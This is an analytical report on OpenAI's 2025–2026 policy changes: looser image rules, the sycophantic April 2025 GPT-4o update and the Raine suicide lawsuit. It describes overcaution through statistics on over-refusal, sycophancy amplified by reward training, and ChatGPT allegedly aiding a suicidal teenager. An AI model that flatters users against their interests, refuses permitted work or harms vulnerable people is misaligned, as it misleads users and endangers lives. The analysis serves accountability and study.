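The chat refusals cut violations by about a third on the outside testers' prompts, and OpenAI kept them even though they more than doubled over-refusal. On the same prompts, the full system still refused about one in five permissible requests for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, where OpenAI had just loosened its written rules. A company that had stopped worrying about safety would not have shipped a system that refused so many permissible requests.

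The real-world prompts produced the most violations, possibly because plainly worded requests get past the safeguards more easily than elaborate attempts to trick them. OpenAI chose these prompts from across its safety categories, so the 6.8% is not the violation rate for all ChatGPT's pictures.

However, the figures cannot show whether OpenAI lowered its standard, because they measure compliance with the new rules. Once the policy permits a picture of a senator in a scene that never happened, that picture no longer counts as a failure, whatever harm it does. OpenAI could have shown how much more it was allowing by running the same prompts through DALL·E 3 and judging both systems by the old rules as well as the new. It compared the two systems on racial and gender bias, but not on how much they allowed.

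### Jang's argument

Two days after the launch, Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* described the change as a move from blanket refusals to "a more precise approach focused on preventing real-world harm". She first called for humility, arguing that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create, because after every launch users find good uses that the staff had not imagined. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed this and recalled in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Willison, 2025) that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, San Francisco's values seemed to be spreading to the whole world through them.

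This is a good argument against policing taste, but a weaker one against rules on deception, which protect people other than the user and the company. The staff also still decided that children needed strict rules and that a swastika in a history lesson did not, and they were probably right about both.

Jang also said that she and her colleagues had caught themselves asking whether people really needed better memes when the same memes could hurt someone. She came to think the question unfair, because it requires small, common pleasures to be justified against hypothetical disasters. Small benefits do add up, but so do rare harms. By November 2026 people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one in a million of those were a damaging fake of a real person, there would be 4,000 such fakes a week.

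She also argued that companies overlook what is lost by doing nothing, since nobody sees the ideas and conversations that a refusal prevents. She is right, and this is another case of one-sided feedback, but OpenAI also rarely hears from voters who believe a fake photograph.

Finally, Jang credited "more precise technical levers". This point bears most directly on the charge of lower standards, because better filters can let a company loosen a rule without lowering its standard. Her points about everyday value and the drawbacks of inaction are instead reasons to accept somewhat more harm in exchange for much more benefit. A company that acts on them has changed its standard, perhaps wisely.

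Jang replied that the charge did not do justice to the team's research, debates and "genuine love & care for users and society". No doubt the team cared, but people can lower a standard even after long and careful debate. She added that OpenAI's policies would certainly change again, and that updating them in response to feedback was not a failure, since "that's the point of iterative deployment". This fairly describes what should happen after a launch, but it does little to justify the launch-day rules, which OpenAI wrote before the public had used the product. OpenAI could base those rules only on experience with earlier systems, and Jang cited very little of it.

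She also repeated a colleague's remark that the safest model is one that refuses everything, just as the safest ship is one that stays in harbour. Few critics wanted a model like that, and the alternative to the new rule on public figures was the old rule, under which ChatGPT refused to draw them but would draw almost anybody else.

### Explanations from competition and politics

Much of the press looked for motives that Jang had left out. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed to competition from Grok 3, which had almost no restrictions on images, and to political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke".

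In the TIME article *How Those Studio Ghibli Memes Are a Sign of OpenAI's Trump-Era Shift*, Perrigo gave two explanations for the looser rules. The first was that OpenAI had been opening up its tools for years under the name of iterative deployment. The second, which he thought was the more immediate cause, was Donald Trump's election in 2024. Trump's allies accused technology companies of censorship, and OpenAI wanted the new administration's help, including an exemption from 781 proposed state laws on AI. OpenAI also had an opponent in the White House in Musk, who was advising Trump while suing the company and running a rival.

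TechCrunch added that Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, had that month asked OpenAI and other companies whether they had colluded with the Biden administration to censor AI. OpenAI had already denied that its looser moderation was politically motivated. It attributed the change to a "long-held belief in giving users more control" and to technology that could now handle sensitive subjects.

The political evidence is circumstantial. Politics better explains when OpenAI loosened its rules than why, because the company had also loosened its rules on faces in 2022, under a Democratic president and amid the same complaints about competitors. Still, pleasing the new government, keeping up with Grok and serving users all favored looser rules, so a company with those aims had no reason to ask which mattered most.

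The launch was good for business. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cited a claim that a million people had signed up in an hour. The American Conservative observed that Altman, long a target of right-wing critics, was suddenly being celebrated. Users made Ghibli-style pictures of the September 11 attacks, Adolf Hitler and the murder of George Floyd, and the White House posted one of an immigration officer detaining someone. A writer quoted in The Week's *The backlash against ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli filter* said it is bad business for a company to criticise a vindictive president who has just celebrated it.

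None of this shows that the new rules were wrong, because a company can correct a bad rule for a selfish reason. Outsiders who suspect such a reason should give less weight to the company's assurances and more to evidence they can check.

### Evidence, better tools or different values?

The rule on physical traits is the clearest correction. OpenAI's model had refused ordinary edits, and Jang explained that it did so because it lacked clear guidelines, and that the refusals unintentionally suggested that being heavier or looking Asian was offensive. Some people will use such edits to mock a classmate, but a filter that blocks the words "make this person heavier" is a poor defence against bullying. OpenAI acknowledged that only the victim may be able to recognise some kinds of harassment.

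Hate symbols are a harder case. OpenAI changed its values by giving weight to educational and cultural uses that it had previously been willing to lose, but it also relied on better tools. A model that reasons about a whole image can distinguish a museum poster from a recruitment poster, which a list of banned symbols cannot do. But Jang wrote that OpenAI was still "iterating on technical methods" for refusing harmful uses, so the company loosened the rule before the tools were finished. The published tests group hate symbols with gore and self-harm, so it is impossible to tell from them how well the model distinguished acceptable uses of hate symbols from harmful ones.

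OpenAI justified its looser rules on public figures mainly by appealing to values. It wanted to permit satire and political speech, and it did not want to decide who counted as important. It cited no pilot, abuse figures or study of the 250,000 requests it had refused before the 2024 election, although a sample of those requests could have shown what people wanted the pictures for.

OpenAI had banned these images because they could deceive people, and better tools did not solve that problem. A classifier can recognise nudity or blood in a picture of a president much more easily than it can recognise deception, since a caption added later can make an innocent-looking picture of two politicians shaking hands deceptive. The addendum's list of material that OpenAI would still block for public figures ends with "other areas", but it does not name deception.

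Labels on the pictures might have helped. At launch OpenAI attached C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, and had an internal tool for recognising its own images. Metadata disappears when someone takes a screenshot. An invisible watermark is harder to remove. OpenAI did not announce one at launch but had added one by April 2026.

The critics were largely right about deception. OpenAI allowed a kind of picture it had considered too risky, using a model that made more convincing ones, before it had a strong safeguard against the risk. The gain for satire and political speech may justify accepting more risk, but Jang presented the policy as more precise, not as more tolerant of risk.

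### Who has to opt out

Jang presented the opt-out list as a way to let people "decide for themselves" whether ChatGPT could depict them. The list gives people more control than they would have without it, but OpenAI still treats those who do nothing as having given permission, even though they have not decided anything.

On launch day, Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out. Two weeks later, UTS noted a large number of images of public figures and said that Australian politicians had apparently either decided against opting out or did not know they could. Because people have to know about the opt-out to use it, it protects film stars with lawyers better than local councillors.

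Artists and writers had made this complaint before about AI training data. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, they object that an opt-out makes creators do the work of excluding themselves when developers should be asking for consent. OpenAI had itself criticised opt-out proposals as difficult to implement. In a letter published by the US senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI also referred to its policies against using "someone's likeness without their permission". That is hard to reconcile with the March 2025 rules, under which a user could ask for a picture of a senator without the senator's permission.

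An opt-in rule would nearly eliminate political satire, because few politicians would consent to an unflattering cartoon of themselves. Even the opt-out lets a politician block every cartoon of themselves, including the fair ones, which conflicts with OpenAI's hopes for political speech.

The opt-out list also doesn't protect the audience. If a candidate is happy to appear in fake pictures with cheering crowds, the voters who believe the pictures are harmed, and they cannot opt out. A rule that allowed drawings of public figures but refused realistic scenes would protect both satire and voters better than either default.

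Outsiders also find the list hard to audit, because a refusal looks the same whether the person has opted out or a filter has blocked the scene. Late in 2025 the Tow Center, a research group at Columbia University, asked six generators for pictures of 15 well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reported that ChatGPT allowed pictures of about half of them, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York.

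### How the rules changed up to December 2026

OpenAI's first adjustment seems to have been a tighter rule on copyright, which users would have learned of through refusals. DailyAI's *OpenAI shut down the Ghibli craze* (2025) reported on 2 April that ChatGPT had begun to resist most prompts containing the word "Ghibli". The Decoder also saw such refusals occasionally, and thought they conflicted with OpenAI's stated rules.

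OpenAI's later models made more convincing pictures. When GPT Image 1.5 came out in December 2025, *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT image generator makes faking photos easy* noted that the filters usually stopped sexual and violent images, but that users could still make embarrassing pictures of people without their consent, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

In April 2026 OpenAI addressed deception more directly in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which warned that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes (fake images of real people or events), including political ones, and stated that such images violated OpenAI's usage policies. In its standard mode the model produced 685 violating images from 3,112 prompts written to provoke them. The safeguards caught 658 and missed 27, or 0.9% of all prompts. A slower mode that reasons before drawing made far fewer violating images, but its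 safeguards caught a smaller share of them, so violating images got through for about the same percentage of prompts.

That 0.9% can't be compared directly with the 2.9% of March 2025, because the prompts were different and OpenAI had changed how it judged the results, from matching images against categories to estimating "real harmful-output risk". Even the same model can score differently on different prompts. In September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* put the rate for Images 2.0 at 1.64% on another set of prompts, and the rate for the better of its two new models at 1.09%. For political images the rate fell from 1.06% to 0.35%. Those percentages fit a set of about 280 prompts, so the improvement would be from three images to one, and OpenAI does not call it statistically significant.

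OpenAI loosened its rules in 2025 because it thought ChatGPT refused too much. Neither card reports an over-refusal rate, so readers cannot tell from them whether that problem has shrunk.

In the spring of 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tried to get six image generators to fake evidence of election fraud. It repeated the tests in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one company. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, praises OpenAI in particular. In the spring, ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes, and its fast mode would remove a "fictional" watermark from a forged government memo that the slower mode refused to alter. By October, ChatGPT consistently answered prompts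 about election fraud with cartoons.

That same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator had produced false images of midterm candidates in 80% of its tests. DALL·E's rate in NewsGuard's 2024 test was 10%, but the prompts were different, so the rate has not necessarily risen eightfold. Some increase would be expected after OpenAI ended its blanket refusal to depict candidates.

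The 80% is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figure for political images, which is below 1%. NewsGuard may have used more effective prompts, or OpenAI may permit many false pictures of candidates and so count them as safe in its tests. In those tests, 90% of the attempts with political prompts produced an image that OpenAI's grader rated safe. If OpenAI published some of those prompts and images, outsiders could see what it permits.

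The watermark has helped people who check for it. On 2 September 2026 an account on X posted a fake photograph of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it to OpenAI's tools the next day through SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. But most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not recognise AI-generated pictures, even ones they had made, so a voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may get the wrong answer.

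On 4 December 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's latest generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, carrying false claims about European leaders. A convincing front page needs legible text, which OpenAI had identified in March 2025 as both useful and risky.

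## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: when user feedback misleads

A month after OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's rules on images, it released an update that made the chatbot flatter its users and agree with them far too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It had not loosened its rules on sycophancy, which the Model Spec explicitly discouraged. The behaviour got worse anyway, partly because OpenAI had given more weight in training to what users said they liked.

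### How user feedback enters a model

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI uses these ratings to train models and to choose between versions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, the system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

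The weight given to each signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality makes up 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If popularity makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

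In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how such a model can learn to reward agreement for its own sake. The paper's theorems show that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Training can therefore increase flattery even if the reward model scores honest answers higher on average, as long as the few highest-scoring answers are flattering.

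OpenAI runs A/B tests to choose between versions. It gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they use the product.

### The update and its withdrawal

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

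The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users in the A/B test liked it. Engineers had built many candidates, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

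Staff who know the Model Spec well also talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could have checked their impression, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched HH because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

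Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific objection.

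OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged more serious effects too, saying the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

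OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", but compared the longer account published on 2 May to a good report on a service outage.

### Changes to the release process

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also said it would:

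- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' judgement
- let volunteers try some models before launch
- give long-term user satisfaction more weight in its use of feedback
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

These changes tightened OpenAI's process without changing its rule against flattery. OpenAI had not checked before launch whether its models followed that rule. Outsiders who compared successive versions of the Model Spec would have missed the problem, so they need regular measurements of how the models behave as well as the published rules.

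The promise to act on testers' unease is sensible but hard to verify, because outsiders rarely hear about launches that a company blocks. OpenAI also did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the warning about HH should have seemed at the time.

### Why people approve of answers that harm them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the gap between what users approve of and what benefits them. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, other users had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

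They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined being in someone else's dispute.

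Across the experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they were also 13% more likely to want to use the flattering chatbot again. A/B tests measure similar things, so a company that relied on them would have picked the flattering version.

The experiments have limits. All participants lived in the United States, there was no neutral chatbot for comparison, and the main results concern what people intended to do. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because Reddit users had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

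Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 real, user-rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their own values, often with signs of regret, such as wishing they hadn't sent a message Claude had drafted.

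Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users recognise, but harm that users enjoy may look like success. This evidence is observational, so Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same people would have rated a more honest answer.

An average can also hide rare harms. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this does not mean that ChatGPT caused them. An A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Even if all seven switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

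### How strongly people prefer agreement

The conclusion that people just want to hear that they are right is too simple. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three datasets in which people had chosen between AI answers. It separated justified agreement, such as confirming a correct fact, from agreement with claims that needed correction.

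| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was modest, and often strongest where agreement was justified. But on invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters in the Chatbot Arena dataset favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The effect of feedback on a model therefore depends on whom the company asks and how. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button is probably closer to Chatbot Arena, since users of both judge answers to their own questions.

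Replacing users with an AI judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for desirable qualities. Its instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on instructions for 20 such qualities, one at a time. The small model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite qualities. The difference is small, given that they had deliberately picked qualities likely to cause trouble.

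Personalisation had a larger effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This is awkward for OpenAI, whose response to the April update included more personalisation. Personalisation lets users ask for less flattery, but a system may also flatter users more when it has more information about them.

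### User selection as a hidden reward

User approval can shape a model even if the company never trains on ratings. People post the AI answers they like online, and developers later train new models on web text. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied this cycle in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, using "iterative deployment" in a narrower sense than OpenAI does.

They proved that training a model only on the answers people keep pushes it in the same direction as a simple form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each kept answer and 0 for each discarded one. The reward multiplies an answer's influence on the model, so discarded answers have no influence and kept ones have the same influence as in ordinary training. Users set the reward by what they choose to keep, and nobody at the company writes it down or checks whether it conflicts with safety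 training.

To test the effect, they gave a small model, Qwen3 4B, 1,000 tasks in each of three kinds of planning puzzle. A program kept only the correct solutions, which they used to train the next generation of the model. After five generations, the model solved 196% more tasks in two of the puzzles and 401% more in the third. In a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, it went from 52 solved tasks to 154. Without the selection step it reached only about 79, despite training on 11 times as many examples.

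Selection helped here because the program kept only correct answers. People also keep answers for other reasons. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, users are twice as likely to keep a flattering answer as an honest one, and each new model reproduces the mix that users kept. Over four generations, the flattering share would rise to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%. If users were only 10% more likely to keep a flattering answer, reaching 80% would take about 29 generations. A weak preference may therefore do little harm over a few updates, unless the training method exaggerates it.

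### What public complaint caught and what it missed

OpenAI concluded that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. The speed of the rollback supports this. Public complaints exposed the fault within about three days, and OpenAI could replace the model for everyone, which it could not have done with GPT-2.

But the A/B test was real-world use too, and its results were misleading. People who enjoy a compliment in private may find the same compliment ridiculous when a stranger posts it online. The episode is better evidence for public scrutiny than for learning from ratings and usage figures. It is also weak evidence that OpenAI had to release the update to discover the fault, since its own testers had sensed a problem before the release.

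Public complaints also exposed only the most obvious version of the problem. The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI described GG's answers as "more balanced", but Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

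OpenAI came closer to lowering a standard when it kept GG than when it launched HH. It launched HH by mistake, but it kept GG after its chief executive had publicly acknowledged the flaw.

In March, before HH, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, not psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Several families have sued. The cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot, but people who believe that a chatbot uniquely understands them are unlikely to report it as faulty.

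GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying customers objected (OpenAI, 2026). In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

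OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but The Decoder reported that more than 20,000 people had signed petitions, including one to retire Altman instead. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users trying to recreate the model for themselves. Altman acknowledged that some people loved the model and that it had harmed others.

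## ChatGPT's rules on self-harm and adult content, 2022–2026

The sycophantic update of April 2025 changed ChatGPT's behaviour but not OpenAI's written rules. A 16-year-old died by suicide that month, and his parents' lawsuit concerns the rules themselves. OpenAI had rewritten its instructions on suicide and self-harm twice in the year before his death, and the parents allege that it did so to keep users talking. But the newer instructions are closer to what suicide-prevention research recommends.

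OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would loosen ChatGPT's rules on sexual content for adults, but it postponed the change twice and shelved it in March 2026.

### Three versions of the self-harm rule

OpenAI's first guidelines for ChatGPT date from July 2022. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported that the company updated them in December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch, and published them the following February. The guidelines listed seven kinds of inappropriate content that ChatGPT should decline to produce, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". One was content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.

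That rule clearly covered a request for an essay in praise of suicide, and "depicts" was broad enough to cover a scene in a novel. It was much less clear whether the rule applied to someone who writes that they want to die, because that person has not requested any content.

In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024). Under the *Model Spec*, ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm", so it must refuse to advise anyone on how to die. When users are in distress, it should let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation".

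OpenAI classed the ban on encouraging self-harm as a rule, which users and developers cannot override, and the instruction to stay as a default, which they generally can.

The next major revision, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), came out on 12 February 2025. It kept the ban word for word and again gave it a level of authority that users and developers cannot override.

| Version | Self-harm content | Users in distress |
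|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts it | Not addressed in the refusal rule |
| May 2024 | Never encourage or enable it | Listen, encourage support, give crisis resources; do not change or quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | Same ban; always advise immediate help if danger is imminent | Same approach in more detail; "never" change or quit the conversation |

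The 2025 version also gave examples of bad answers to a user who says they might kill themselves. In one, the chatbot says it feels uncomfortable and changes the subject. In another, it says it is not a therapist and gives a crisis line number. OpenAI marked even the second as a violation, apparently because it is so cold.

OpenAI loosened its content rule in 2024, when it dropped the word "depicts". It also told ChatGPT to keep talking to people in distress, which the 2022 refusal rule had not done. Neither version of the rules permitted ChatGPT to help anyone harm themselves.

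### The case for staying in the conversation

When a person tells ChatGPT they want to die and it refuses to discuss it, they lose the listener they chose. They may not look for another, and they may learn to hide such thoughts.

Research gives little support to the common fear that talking about suicide will put the idea into someone's head. Dazzi and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking people about suicide led to a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. Gould and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, studied 2,342 American high-school students and found that those who had answered questions about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal two days later than those who had not.

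ChatGPT can also stay with a person while refusing a request. In the 2025 Spec's model answer to a question about self-harm methods, it declines to help, gives a crisis number and offers to keep listening, much as a good crisis counsellor would.

This is a good argument against ending the conversation, but the studies tested questions asked by researchers, usually in a single session, not months of conversation with software that is available all night and tends to agree with its users. A counsellor can also hear that a caller is getting worse, consult a colleague and send help. The published instructions let ChatGPT recommend help but gave it no way to send any.

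Clinicians also do not always agree on what a chatbot should say. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, describes the detailed guides that the company uses to define good and bad answers and to train its models. It reports that clinicians who judged answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so that is about 1.2 million people, and even a small improvement or mistake in the rules affects many of them.

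The argument for staying also depends on ChatGPT's safeguards working throughout the conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might give a crisis line number at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violated its rules.

Long conversations are riskier even without any such decline. If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously harmful, the chance of at least one such reply is about 1% over 10 replies and about 26% over 300. An instruction never to quit therefore needs a safeguard for the longest conversations, and neither version of the Model Spec included one.

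### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a student in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the *First Amended Complaint* in October. The account below is the family's, and OpenAI disputes much of it.

The family alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant and drew him away from the people around him. From January 2025, it allegedly gave him information about suicide methods, and it allegedly offered to help write a farewell note. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him not to leave one. His use allegedly grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

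*OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the October amendment raised the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The change could increase the damages, but the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

They rely heavily on the published rules. They allege that OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide until May 2024, then instructed it to stay in such conversations, and in February 2025 removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. They say OpenAI did this because refusals interrupted people's use of ChatGPT and weakened their attachment to it. Jay Edelson, one of the lawyers, also told Ostrovsky that OpenAI had cut months of safety testing to a week in order to beat Google's Gemini.

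The complaint also quotes Altman's defence of iterative deployment as a way of "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low", although the life of a user in crisis was at stake.

### How the allegations compare with the documents

In their account of 2022, the lawyers read the guideline they reproduce as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but it only required ChatGPT to refuse certain content. ChatGPT may have behaved as if there were such a ban, but the evidence for that would have to come from its answers.

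The lawyers' account of February 2025 is weaker still. The Spec of May 2024 had no list headed "disallowed content", so OpenAI could not have removed self-harm from it. The 2025 revision introduced the list and put the ban on encouraging self-harm in a different chapter, called "Take extra care in risky situations". Despite its mild-sounding heading, that chapter also forbids ChatGPT to help anyone commit a crime. The lawyers acknowledge later in the complaint that the ban on encouraging self-harm remained.

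They also argue that OpenAI made the rules impossible to follow, because ChatGPT had to assume users had good intentions and could not ask about them. The ban on asking appears in the 2025 rules on illicit behaviour, such as building a bomb. In 2024 OpenAI had told ChatGPT to ask clarifying questions when a request was unclear.

Timing is also a problem, because by the family's own account ChatGPT was discussing methods with Adam in January, before the February revision. It is also uncertain when either document began to affect the chatbot. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Model Spec in that form, and publishing new instructions for a model does not immediately change it.

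If the quoted conversations are accurate, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's published rules. No version of those rules allowed it to help with a farewell note or discourage a boy from letting his family find out. The family's stronger allegations therefore concern OpenAI's failure to make ChatGPT follow the rules and what the company knew about that failure.

Edelson PC points to test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had scored 100% in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The later tests were probably harder in other ways too, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. But OpenAI was telling its model never to leave a conversation, so it should have known how well the model behaved in long ones.

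The instruction also deserves some of the criticism, because "never" leaves no exception for a conversation that is making the person worse. OpenAI could have told ChatGPT to stop discussing the subject at some point and connect the user with a human, rather than refuse at the start or carry on for months.

The complaint's evidence of motive is mostly circumstantial. GPT-4o launched five days after the new rules, and OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. OpenAI's later choice of the sycophantic update showed that it cared about engagement, but it released that update two weeks after Adam's death, and caring about engagement in general does not prove that engagement was the reason for this rule. Internal messages from early 2024 would be much better evidence.

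### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

In November 2025, OpenAI filed its answer to the complaint, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed misuse, citing terms that required minors to have a parent's permission and forbade users to get around its safeguards.

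The first point has some support in the complaint, which quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That makes it harder to know what would have happened without the chatbot. It does not excuse harmful answers, because the safeguards are meant for people who are already suicidal. The 100 referrals show that ChatGPT often followed its instructions, but after the first few dozen it should have been obvious that referrals alone were not working.

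The defence is weakest where it relies on the terms of use. OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT, and a rule requiring parental permission does little if nobody checks that it was given.

Ostrovsky reports that in a September interview, Altman had instead described suicides among users as cases in which ChatGPT failed to save a life, without accepting responsibility for the deaths. The number of such deaths can't show whether ChatGPT caused any of them, so the content of the conversations matters a great deal.

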